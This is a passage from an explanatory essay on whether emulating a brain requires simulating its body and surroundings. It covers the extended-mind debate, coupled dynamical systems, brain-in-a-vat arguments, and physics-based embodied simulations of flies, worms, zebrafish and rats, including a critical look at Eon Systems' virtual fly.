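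The computing resources needed depend on the level of detail. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. On paper, that is enough for the five-compartment human model twice over, though slow communication could keep it from running in real time. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre and to be a few decades away. But if the brain required the 10^30 operations per second at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, El Capitan would take about 18,000 years to simulate one second. Chirimuuta leaves open whether the limit is today's technology or something closer to a cosmic shortage of resources, and suggests estimating what it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a single neural circuit.

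## Deciding whether the body and surroundings are part of the system

Most of the computing estimates above are for a brain alone. People agree that a brain needs a body to keep it alive and carry out its commands, and a world to act on, but they disagree about whether the body and the world only affect the mind or are parts of it.

Causal dependence means that thinking or perceiving needs something else in order to happen, as a flame needs a match to light it. Constitution means that the other thing is part of the thinking or perceiving, as hot gas is part of the flame. Removing something isn't enough to show which relation holds, because its loss can impair thinking in either case. People lose consciousness within seconds if their heart stops, but hardly anyone concludes that pumping blood is part of mental arithmetic. So if losing a limb, a tool or a companion impairs someone's thinking,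 that is evidence of causal dependence, but showing constitution requires a further argument.

The choice of boundary determines what a simulation has to reproduce. It has to reproduce the body and surroundings if they are part of the system, but if they are only causes of what the brain does, anything that affects the simulated brain in the right way can replace them.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the best-known argument for constitution in *The Extended Mind*. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would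 count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers think we should count the turning on the screen too, since the only difference is where it happens.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was available to guide her. The notebook entry is available to guide Otto in the same way, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. He therefore has a different belief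 and walks to a different street.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every reference book as part of its owner's mind. They count Otto's notebook because he consults it constantly, finds the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are unsure whether the notebook must meet this condition to count. They allow that experiences, unlike beliefs, may depend only on what happens inside the head. So even if they are right about Otto's beliefs, it doesn't follow that his consciousness extends into the notebook.

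Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that this confuses coupling with constitution. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls, but it isn't part of the muscle. To show that a notebook is part of Otto's mind, we would need a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't come from a convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street only because people have agreed to use them that way, but a person's thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. They add that brains and tools process information by different principles, and that human memory follows psychological laws.

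Andy Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that some thinking uses conventional meanings too. For example, a person may reason about sets by imagining overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for shared members by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but not how a mental image of them gets its meaning. Clark also suggests that scientists may yet find laws that cover both brains and notebooks, but Adams and Aizawa point out that he doesn't offer one. Their position is partly empirical. As Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, a defence of the extended mind, they accept that cognition could logically extend beyond the brain but deny that it actually does.

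Being coupled to something doesn't make it part of the system, but the argument about Otto also relies on his notebook playing the same role as Inga's memory. Whether it does depends on how finely we describe the role. Both store an address and guide a walk there, but memories fade, interfere with one another and change when people recall them, while writing in a notebook mostly stays the same. A functionalist therefore faces the same choice as a modeller deciding how much biological detail to keep. Leaving out enough detail to count the notebook as memory would also make memory easier to simulate. If the description is detailed enough to exclude the notebook, it would exclude crude simulations too.

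The dispute hardly matters for predicting behaviour. If engineers copied Otto's brain but not his notebook, the copy wouldn't know where the museum was, whether or not we count the notebook's entries as beliefs. A text file could hold the entries, though the simulated Otto would need eyes and hands to use them. The dispute does matter if someone claims to have copied all of Otto's beliefs, because if Clark and Chalmers are right, a perfect scan of his brain doesn't support that claim.

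### A rhythm that neither part has alone

Some properties clearly belong to a coupled pair and to neither part alone. Suppose a controller's state *x* sets the speed of a limb, and the limb's position *y* feeds back to the controller:

*x*′ = −4*y*

*y*′ = *x*

The prime means the rate of change per second. Together the equations give *y*″ = −4*y*, which describes an oscillation with a period of 2π/√4, or about 3.1 seconds. If the limb starts at 1 and the controller at 0, then *y* = cos 2*t* and *x* = −2 sin 2*t*.

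If we cut the feedback, the controller receives 0 instead of *y*. Then *x*′ = 0, so the controller keeps its value, and the limb either moves at a constant speed or stays still. Neither part produces a rhythm by itself.

Now suppose we feed the controller a recording of *y* from an earlier run. If it starts in the right state, it goes through exactly the same states as before, and someone watching only the controller couldn't tell the difference. The difference appears if something pushes the limb 0.5 further out at the top of its swing:

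| What the controller receives | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| The limb's actual position | Limb swings between −1 and 1, controller between −2 and 2 | Limb swings between −1.5 and 1.5, controller between −3 and 3 |
| A recording of the limb's position | The same | Limb swings between −0.5 and 1.5, controller still between −2 and 2 |
| Nothing | Controller stays constant, limb drifts or stays still | Controller stays constant, limb stays displaced by 0.5 |

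The coupled pair has no friction, so it doesn't undo the push, but the controller responds and the limb keeps swinging around its old centre. With the recording, the controller doesn't respond and the limb stays off centre. Small errors also have larger effects with the recording. If the controller starts at 0.1 instead of 0, the coupled limb swings about 0.1% further. With the recording, the limb drifts by 0.1 every second, so after ten seconds the error is as large as its normal swing to one side.

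In the 1990s, Randall Beer, John Gallagher and Hillel Chiel found a similar dependence in small neural networks that they produced by simulated evolution. The networks controlled a simulated insect's walking, and the researchers selected those that carried it furthest. Sensors could supply the angle of each leg to the network. When the sensors worked throughout the evolution, some of the resulting networks depended on them. Without feedback, their activity settled to a constant level and the insect stopped walking. When the sensors never worked, the successful networks generated a rhythm of their own. When the sensors worked only some of the time, the evolved networks could make the insect walk with or without feedback, but used feedback to adjust their timing when they had it.

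An animal can use feedback without depending on it for its rhythm, so experimenters have to interrupt the loop to find out whether it does. A lamprey's spinal cord, for instance, can produce the swimming rhythm even when removed from the body, if the right chemicals excite it. If a walking controller loses its rhythm without feedback, the controller and the body together constitute the walking rhythm. It takes another argument to show that a belief or an experience is also constituted this way.

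The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a broader claim using the governor, a device that James Watt adapted in the eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine down. The angle θ of the arms from the vertical obeys

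θ″ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

where ω is the engine's speed, *n* a constant set by the gearing, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction. The three terms describe the outward effect of the spin, the pull of gravity and the drag at the hinges. The arms are steady when cos θ = *g*/(*ln*²ω²). If they are half a metre long and the spindle turns with the engine, they settle at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute, and at about 66 degrees at 66 turns a minute.

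This equation takes the engine's speed as given. To explain how the governor steadies the engine, we need a second equation for how the valve changes that speed. A computer-controlled governor could do the same job in steps, by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and moving the valve. In Watt's governor, the arm angle and the engine speed continuously change each other without these steps, and van Gelder thought this relationship was too close to say that one represents the other. He suggested that minds are more like Watt's governor than like digital computers. In a passage quoted in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, he and Robert Port wrote that the cognitive system is the nervous system, body and environment together.

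Enactivists explain the mind through an organism's activity in its world. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks they rely too heavily on intuitions about devices as simple as the governor. He suggests a better model is the MONIAC, a machine built in 1949 that calculated the behaviour of a national economy using water flowing between tanks. Like the governor, the MONIAC changed continuously, but it was a computer.

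The governor shows that a device can regulate something without following a step-by-step procedure, but not that brains work this way. A digital computer can still solve the governor's equations. If van Gelder is right, a digital simulation of a mind may be accurate without being the same kind of system as a mind.

### Replaying, simulating or connecting

Someone simulating a brain can replay a recording of any part of the brain's body or surroundings, simulate that part, or connect the simulated brain to the real thing. They can use different methods for different parts.

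**Replaying** recorded input takes the least computation, and it loses nothing if the brain can't affect what it receives. A recorded radio broadcast is as good as a live one for a listener who can't phone in. A recording of the signals from a person's eyes is much less useful, because people move their eyes several times a second. If the original person looked right and the simulated brain looks left, the recording still supplies the view on the right. Noise and chaos would soon make the two brains behave differently even if they started out identical. A modeller can therefore replay the changing brightness of the sun, but has to recalculate the light reaching the eyes.

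A replay can still be useful for testing how a brain responds to a fixed input. The controller in the example still follows *x*′ = −4*y* and would respond correctly to a different recording, but the limb no longer affects it. Kanai and Ma require a simulation to preserve what would have happened under other conditions. A brain running on recorded input can meet this standard if the target is the brain alone, but not if it is the brain and body together.

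Simulating the body and surroundings preserves the loop, so the simulated person can do things that the original never did. It also lets an experimenter pause the world or repeat an event exactly. However, it takes more computing power, and errors in the model feed back into the brain. If the simulated limb in the example moves at 90% of the correct speed, the period increases from 3.14 to 3.31 seconds, and after ten cycles of the real limb the simulated one is half a cycle behind. A brain that can learn might adapt, as people adapt to heavy boots, but it would then be adapted to a body that differs from the original.

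Connecting the simulated brain to a real body and surroundings preserves features of the world that nobody knows how to model, but it requires hardware, and the brain has to run in real time. Small delays can have large effects. If the limb's position takes an extra tenth of a second to reach the controller, each swing is about 1.9 times as large as the one before, and after five cycles the swing is more than 20 times its original size. Living nervous systems cope with delays, but they developed with those particular delays. Working simulations of animals have used both virtual bodies and robots.

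### What the vat has to do

The sensorimotor theory of perception raises the question of whether the body and surroundings are part of experience, as well as of belief and movement. The philosopher Alva Noë, among others, holds that seeing consists in the whole loop of moving and sensing. He thinks a practical grasp of how things look different as we move guides this loop, and he infers that a creature needs a body like ours to perceive as we do. Ned Block objects that Noë mistakes a cause of experience for part of it. Block thinks a brain with no body would have the same experience if it somehow got into the right state.

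Block's reply relies on an old thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a vat while a computer stimulates its nerves. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that the vat would have to supply blood or something like it, and direct more of it to whichever neurons were active. Because the brain generates much of its own activity, nobody could schedule this supply in advance, so the brain and the vat would have to regulate each other. The vat would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes. Each stimulus would disturb the brain's chemistry, which the vat would have to correct.

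Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any vat that could do all this would be a substitute body. It wouldn't need to be made of flesh, but it would maintain itself and let the brain control its own contact with the world. If they are right, the thought experiment keeps the brain the same but replaces the body rather than removing it, so it doesn't show that a brain can have normal experiences without a body.

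This is a good argument for causal dependence but a weaker one for constitution. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that the state of a person's brain might entirely fix their experience, even if nobody could separate the brain from a body. But they think an explanation of consciousness that mentions only the brain would fail. In reply to Block, they say that a brain that went through the right states without a body would no more have experiences than a stomach that went through the right states without a body would digest. This reply assumes that experience resembles digestion in this respect, which Block denies.

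Their argument needs some changes before it applies to a simulation. A modeller can set a simulated neuron's oxygen to a constant level and leave out the circulation, which living tissue needs to survive. This may or may not change how the neurons behave, and modellers can test it by comparing versions with and without a simulated blood supply. The loop between movement and sensation is harder to leave out, because a simulated brain that moves its eyes still needs visual input that matches where they point.

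Thompson and Cosmelli think the brain would need real senses and limbs, because they accept Daniel Dennett's argument that no computer could calculate or store all the stimulation. The storage part is convincing, because a person who glances in one of ten directions three times a second has 10^180 possible sequences of glances in a minute. But a program that calculates each view when the person looks needs only 180 views a minute. Virtual-reality headsets already work this way, although they stimulate the eyes instead of a million separate nerve fibres. Calculating the stimulation in full detail could still take too much computing power, but not because of the number of possible sequences.

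Clark thinks that beliefs can extend into notebooks, but he has suggested a reason to keep consciousness inside the head. Experience may require groups of neurons to synchronise to within a millisecond, and the body may be too slow to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light crosses the eye faster than neurons can build up coordinated activity, so the body isn't always the slow part. They also distinguish the rapidly changing contents of experience from being conscious at all. Wakefulness changes slowly and involves brain regions that regulate the body. These replies weaken Clark's argument, but they don't show that the body is part of consciousness, because slow bodily processes could merely support wakefulness, as a heartbeat does.

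### Whether interaction goes beyond Turing machines

A system that interacts with its surroundings may also seem to do something that no Turing machine can, because its input keeps arriving in response to its output. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that interactive systems are more powerful for this reason. For example, someone driving home can't work out every turn of the wheel before setting off, because they don't know what the other drivers will do, which depends partly on how they themselves drive.

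Wegner is right that someone driving home keeps responding to new input, rather than calculating one output from one complete input. But this doesn't show that the driver does anything a program can't. At each moment, the driver's next action depends on the state of their brain and the latest input. If a program can calculate that action and keeps its memory between inputs, it can do so again whenever new input arrives, just as an ordinary computer responds to each key someone types.

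Another reply is to include the environment in the computation. The equation *x*′ = −4*y* can't be solved without information about the limb. Once we add *y*′ = *x*, a program that receives two starting numbers can calculate everything that follows. Similarly, a program that simulates a brain, a body and a world needs no further input. This works if the world's behaviour is computable to the required accuracy, or random with probabilities that a program can calculate. If the world contained a hypercomputer, a brain or a laptop connected to it could answer questions that no Turing machine can, so this ability wouldn't be unique to brains.

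Wegner's argument does support a practical limit on self-contained simulations. Nobody can describe the real world completely, so these simulations have to use a simplified version of it. The simulated person may never meet the surprises that the original would have. Connecting the simulation to the real world avoids this problem but brings back the need for hardware and speed.

### When a wider boundary does more than add work

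For most functionalists, including the body and surroundings in the system makes a simulation larger but not impossible. Kanai and Ma would accept either virtual or physical counterparts of both. Chandaria and colleagues classify theories of consciousness using a hierarchy of five levels of functional description, one of which is the organism with its environment. If a theory places consciousness at this level, a simulation has to reproduce more than the brain's computation, but another system might still share the organisation that the theory describes.

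In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) distinguishes three things that a human body does. It physically realises the mind, links it to an environment through cause and effect, and gives it an immediate practical grasp of that environment. In people, one body does all three. Wolfendale argues that these functions could be separated, so that a brain might control a distant android, or a virtual figure might serve as somebody's body. Our bodies enable us to think, but that doesn't show that every possible thinker needs a body like ours. This is a fair reply to arguments from human biology alone, though it doesn't show that any particular virtual body is good enough.

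On some views, simulating the body and surroundings along with the brain may not be enough to reproduce the mind. Thompson and Cosmelli hold that consciousness is a process by which a living organism regulates itself, so a program that only calculates this regulation may not be conscious, however much of the body it simulates. If perceiving is a relation to real objects, as many enactivists think, a simulated person in a virtual kitchen doesn't see a tomato, although a simulated brain connected to a camera and a robot might. And if van Gelder is right that minds are dynamical systems of a fundamentally different kind from digital computers, adding the body and the world to a program doesn't make it that kind of system.

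In *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, Cappuccio (2017) finds a different conflict, between embodied theories and mind uploading. In his view, embodied theories tie an individual mind's identity to the details of its physical make-up, while uploading assumes that a mind can move from one physical system to another. He doesn't think the problem lies in functionalism, and he treats the possibility of artificial consciousness as secondary. On this view, a simulation with a complete body and world might have a mind, but not the mind of the person whose brain was scanned.

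## Connecting a simulated brain to a body and a world

The fly brain that Shiu and colleagues simulated has no muscles or skin, or even the nerve cord that moves the legs. To put such a brain in a closed loop, engineers have to build a body, connect its senses to the right sensory neurons and its muscles to the right motor neurons, decide how often brain and body exchange signals, and fill in whatever nobody has measured. Some simulations omit sensory feedback altogether. *Integrating Brain and Biomechanical Models* describes one such simulation, of a jumping locust, and classes it as an "input-assumption" model.

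### Building the body

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move. At each time step it adds up the forces on every part of the body, including gravity, contact with the ground and the pull of simulated motors called actuators. It then updates each part's speed and position. The fly and rat models in this section use MuJoCo, an open-source engine.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built one of the most detailed simulated fly bodies in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took female flies apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope, and traced 67 rigid parts linked at 66 joints. To find the masses, they weighed 52 flies together, then removed the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn and weighed what was left each time. A whole fly averaged 0.983 mg.

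Other parts of the model are estimates. The team assumed that each body part has the same density throughout and that the wings are rigid. They widened the range of each joint until the model could reach the most extreme postures in pictures of grooming flies. Simulating the swirling air around the wings would have taken too much computing, so they used simplified equations for lift and drag and tuned their coefficients until the fly hovered. Flight stayed stable when they varied those coefficients by 20%.

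The model has no muscles. Its wings have actuators that apply whatever turning force the controller commands, but most other joints have position actuators. A typical position actuator receives a target angle θ\* and applies a torque

*T* = *k*(θ\* − θ)

where θ is the joint's current angle and *k* is a stiffness. If something knocks the leg out of place, the actuator pushes it back although the command hasn't changed. A real fly's nervous system may have to make part of that correction itself, so a simulated brain has an easier job in this body than in a real one. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating the control signals as biologically meaningful and recommend interpreting only the torques.

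A muscle behaves differently. In the standard approximation, called a Hill-type model, its force is

*F* = *F*_max [*a* *f*_L(*l*) *f*_V(*v*) + *f*_P(*l*)]

Here *a* is the muscle's activation, from 0 to 1, and *F*_max is the greatest force it can produce. The functions *f*_L and *f*_V describe how the force depends on the muscle's length *l* and on the speed *v* at which it shortens or lengthens. The last term is the passive resistance of a stretched muscle. The same motor signal therefore has different effects in a bent leg and a straight one.

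*Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) adds Hill-type muscles to three joints of the fly's leg, on the grounds that earlier simulated bodies aren't accurate enough to study how motor circuits coordinate muscles. It builds on NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body developed at the Swiss university EPFL. The second version of NeuroMechFly also includes vision, a sense of smell and rough ground to walk on. Adding muscles to the whole animal would be a large project, because someone would have to find where every muscle attaches. Vaxenburg and colleagues doubt that full anatomical accuracy is practical for joints as complicated as the wing hinge.

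### Connecting the senses and the muscles

Biologists already know what many of a fly's sensory neurons respond to. Some respond to sugar on the legs and others to touch on the antennae, so a modeller can activate those neurons when the virtual fly steps on food or gets dusty. But the modeller often has to guess how fast they should fire for a given amount of sugar or dust.

The motor side is harder. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* (Karashchuk, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each fly leg about 18 muscles and 70 motor neurons, which makes roughly 420 motor neurons for all six legs. Those neurons sit in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A model of the brain alone ends at the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord, so the modeller has to invent a rule that turns their activity into movement.

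Such a rule can hide mistakes. Suppose a modeller makes the fly's turning speed ω proportional to the difference between the firing rates of its right and left steering neurons:

ω = *c*(*r*_right − *r*_left)

If the difference in a real fly is 20 spikes a second and the fly turns at 100 degrees a second, *c* should be 5. If the brain model wrongly produces a difference of only 10, the modeller can set *c* to 10 and the virtual fly will still turn at the right speed. Anyone who tunes *c* by watching the virtual fly's path won't notice the error in the brain model.

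### How often brain and body exchange signals

The brain model and the physics engine usually take turns. The brain runs for a short stretch of simulated time and sends commands to the body, which moves and sends back new sensory input. Shorter turns are more realistic but require more exchanges. Physics engines also need very short time steps of their own. Vaxenburg and colleagues used steps of about 0.1 ms because a fly beats its wings about 200 times a second. On one processor core, their simulation took 42 times longer than real time for flight and 7 times longer for walking, including the time to run the artificial network that controlled the body.

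Living flies have delays too. Karashchuk and colleagues simulated walking with a sensory delay of 10 ms and a motor delay of 30 ms, both based on recordings from real flies. The virtual fly could recover from unexpected pushes, but it became less robust when the delays exceeded the range found in real flies. If a simulated brain and body exchange signals only every 15 ms, a new sensation can reach the brain up to 15 ms late. The longest wait would increase the natural 40 ms total delay by more than a third.

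The interval matters less for behaviour that doesn't rely on constant correction. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes evidence that grooming mostly follows commands the fly's central circuits plan in advance. Flight, by contrast, relies heavily on constant correction. Flies have small club-shaped organs called halteres that work as gyroscopes, and according to *Proprioceptive feedback determines visuomotor gain in Drosophila*, flies with immobilised halteres can't fly freely.

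### Training what nobody has measured

Researchers often fill the remaining gaps with imitation learning. An artificial network tries movements, receives a reward for matching what real animals did on video, and learns to produce those movements over millions of attempts. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained one network to walk from about 64 minutes of recordings and another to fly from 43 seconds. The flight recordings came from a larger species of fruit fly because no better data existed.

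Both networks produced realistic movement. On flight paths kept out of training, the fly's median distance from its target was 0.25 mm. The walking fly kept at least three legs on the ground, as real flies do. It also learned to grip with its feet whenever a leg was bearing weight, although it was never rewarded for gripping.

Real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the flying model changed it by no more than about 10. The comparison is rough because the model represents a different species with a different normal wingbeat, but it shows that a simulated body can follow the right path without using its wings quite as a real fly does.

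These controllers were ordinary artificial networks with no connectome in them. Even the wrong connectome can appear to work if the link between it and the body is trained. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) used a worm's nervous system to make a fly's body walk.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), describes the work much more modestly, as an integration of existing models.

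The brain is Shiu and colleagues' network of identical point neurons, and the body is NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints. The program calculates the brain's response to the latest sensations, lets the body move for 15 ms, then repeats. This interval lasts about three wingbeats, and Eon accepts that it may be too long for some behaviours.

The program uses only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, while oDN1 sets its forward speed and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. The feeding motor neuron MN9 extends the proboscis. These signals go to controllers that can already produce the movements. For walking, Eon slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers that had been trained to imitate real flies.

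| Part of the virtual fly | From measurements of real flies | Chosen by hand, simplified or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Shape, from an X-ray scan | Actuators in place of muscles |
| Brain | Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Identical constants for every neuron; one fitted synapse strength |
| Senses | Which neurons respond to sugar and touch | How strongly each stimulus drives them |
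| Commands | Which descending neurons affect which behaviour | How much firing produces how much movement |
| Leg movements | Recordings of walking flies | Controllers trained to imitate them |
| Timing | None | Exchange every 15 ms |

Eon compares its few descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let us predict what a car will do without simulating its engine. The comparison is fair for predicting where the fly goes, but it doesn't explain how the fly walks, because a fly's nerve cord does far more than carry out the brain's commands. The nerve cord also sends signals to the brain, so leaving it out changes the brain's input as well as its output.

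*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, points out that the missing nerve cord has about 15,000 neurons, which handle the details of leg coordination. It argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk forward.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with its own gait and sense of balance can turn noisy or badly timed commands from the brain into proper steps, so viewers would be seeing the body's program correct the brain's mistakes. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also criticises the virtual world as too simple, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

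These criticisms are right about the video, but they don't undermine the evidence for the brain model, which had predicted feeding and grooming responses in living flies before anyone gave it a body. The body added little to that evidence. Eon admits that the simulated fly's visual activity, which comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' model, is "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

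Accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain model to the body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Eon says that people chose the links between brain and body by hand, and that the training was for the movement controllers. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might make NeuroMechFly walk if someone connected it this way. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works for Eon, said it was fair to say that the fly isn't a full copy.

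The virtual fly's neural connections also have almost no plasticity, or ability to change with experience, and like the brain model, the fly never gets hungry. As of mid-October 2026, Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on the system, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

### Adding the nerve cord

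In September 2026 a large consortium published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It has 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and 124.2 million synaptic connections, according to Троицкий вариант. Producing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The important advance for embodiment is that the brain and nerve cord come from the same animal with the neck intact, so researchers can trace a path from the eyes to the leg motor neurons.

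The cord matters because many of the fly's feedback loops never reach the brain. Researchers who analysed a connectome of the fly's brain and cord found that sensory neurons mostly influence motor neurons in the same part of the body. Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson concludes in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* that these local loops probably drive most of a fly's actions. If she's right, a simulation of the brain alone leaves out the circuits that matter most for movement.

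A map of the nerve cord is not enough to connect a simulated brain to a body. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls the map a potential game changer, but in September 2026 he still considered a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome a research problem. The map also contains no muscles.

At a neuroscience conference that November, a team at Janelia presented a model that adds the missing muscles. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract. They also connected thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals into the nervous system. They then used machine learning to fill in what the wiring didn't specify, extending Lappalainen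 and colleagues' work on vision.

When the researchers prompted this simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons showed a pattern of activity like that in living flies making similar movements. Switching on those neurons while the fly was walking straight made it turn. These results are better evidence than a realistic walk because they test the model's nervous system as well as its leg movements. They would be stronger still if the recordings from living flies had not been used in training. Other groups will be able to investigate questions like this once the team releases the model.

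Combining data from different flies can mix sexes. The simulated body from Vaxenburg and colleagues is female, for example, while the September connectome is male. This probably matters little for walking, since MRC LMB reports that males and females largely share their sensory and motor neurons. A simulation of courtship would need more care, because the differences between the sexes are concentrated in the regions that control such behaviour.

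### Worms, zebrafish and rats

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to embody because it has 302 neurons and about 95 muscle cells along its body. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated the worm's body as many particles representing elastic skin, muscles and pressurized fluid. In 2018 Andrey Palyanov and colleagues showed that this simulated body could crawl and swim. But they supplied the pattern of muscle contractions themselves, so the result supports the body model but provides little evidence about the nervous system.

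BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects detailed compartment models of 136 neurons to a soft body in a three-dimensional world. The neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the neurons sense. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. The team trained the link from motor neurons to muscles, so the zigzag partly results from fitting. When they altered the structure of the nervous system, both the neural activity and the worm's movement changed.

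An older, simpler model gives better evidence about the body's role. Real worms make slow, tight bends when crawling on gel and fast, wide ones when swimming in water. Jordan Boyle, Stefano Berri and Netta Cohen (2012) reproduced the whole range between the two by changing only the virtual surroundings. The simulated worm's neurons sensed how far the body had bent. A thicker medium slowed the bending, which slowed the rhythm, so the nervous system needed no separate program for swimming. An experiment on living worms supports this mechanism. When Quan Wen and colleagues trapped the middle of a worm in a tiny channel and bent it to one side, the part behind the channel bent the same way.

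In 2025, Xiangxiao Liu and colleagues built simZFish, a simulated larval zebrafish, to study how the fish holds its position in a stream. When a larva sees the scene below it drift past, it swims in the same direction, which normally keeps the current from carrying it away. The simulation includes the eyes, the body, the water and a neural network based on circuits biologists had found in real fish. In a virtual river, simZFish swam against the current using vision alone, and a robot with the same kind of controller held its position in a real river.

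The team could also change parts of the simulated fish that are hard to change in a living one. By altering the lens and the wiring of the retina, they found out why fish respond best to movement below and behind them. When they showed the simulation new visual patterns, it predicted types of neural response that nobody had reported, and the team then found them in living fish. Liu and colleagues used only the circuits relevant to this behaviour. A model of the whole brain may soon be possible, because *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset with both the neural activity and the wiring of the same larva.

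No connectome exists for rats, so Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to make a virtual rat copy the movements of real ones. The virtual body, which *MIMIC-MJX* also uses, has 74 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and 38 actuators. They then compared the network's activity with recordings from the real rats' brains. The network's activity predicted that of neurons in two movement-related brain regions better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did.

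Aldarondo and colleagues think both regions solve an inverse problem, working out which forces will produce a desired movement. For a single joint, ignoring gravity and friction, the torque needed is *T* = *Jα*, where α is the desired acceleration and *J* measures how hard the limb is to turn. If we double the mass of every part of the limb, *J* doubles, and the same commands produce half the acceleration. So a brain that has learned to solve this problem has learned something specific to its own body. The network's random variation was greatest where errors did little harm, which helped the virtual rat cope with disturbances.

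### How accurate the body has to be

People who build these models disagree about how closely the body must match the original. Some want every component and every link between components to have a basis in biology. Brunton and Tuthill take this view of virtual animals used as scientific models. Others think a brain needs only a body that responds sensibly to its commands, because brains are plastic and can learn the rest. Even the Carboncopies Foundation, in its criticism of Eon, allows that a ready-made body might be acceptable for steering a person's emulation. But it also wants the emulation to preserve thoughts, memories and emotions.

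Part of this disagreement comes from different aims. Researchers who want to find out how the nerve cord controls a fly's leg need an accurate simulated leg, because an inaccurate one would require different commands. Engineers who want a simulated person to be able to get around may need only a body that the person can learn to use.

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and after about a week he could move around fairly well. David Linden and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1999, and their volunteers also learned to act normally but still saw the world as inverted. So people can relearn to coordinate seeing and moving without their visual experience returning to what it was.

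Simpler animals adapt too. Misha Ahrens and colleagues (2012) paralysed larval zebrafish and used the signals in their motor nerves to move a virtual scene. When the researchers made the scene respond less to each attempt to swim, the fish tried harder. Alexander Isakov and colleagues (2016) found that flies missing a front leg veered to one side at first but regained a balanced walk over time. Flies with an impaired sense of limb position recovered much less, which suggests that flies normally use feedback from their remaining legs to adjust.

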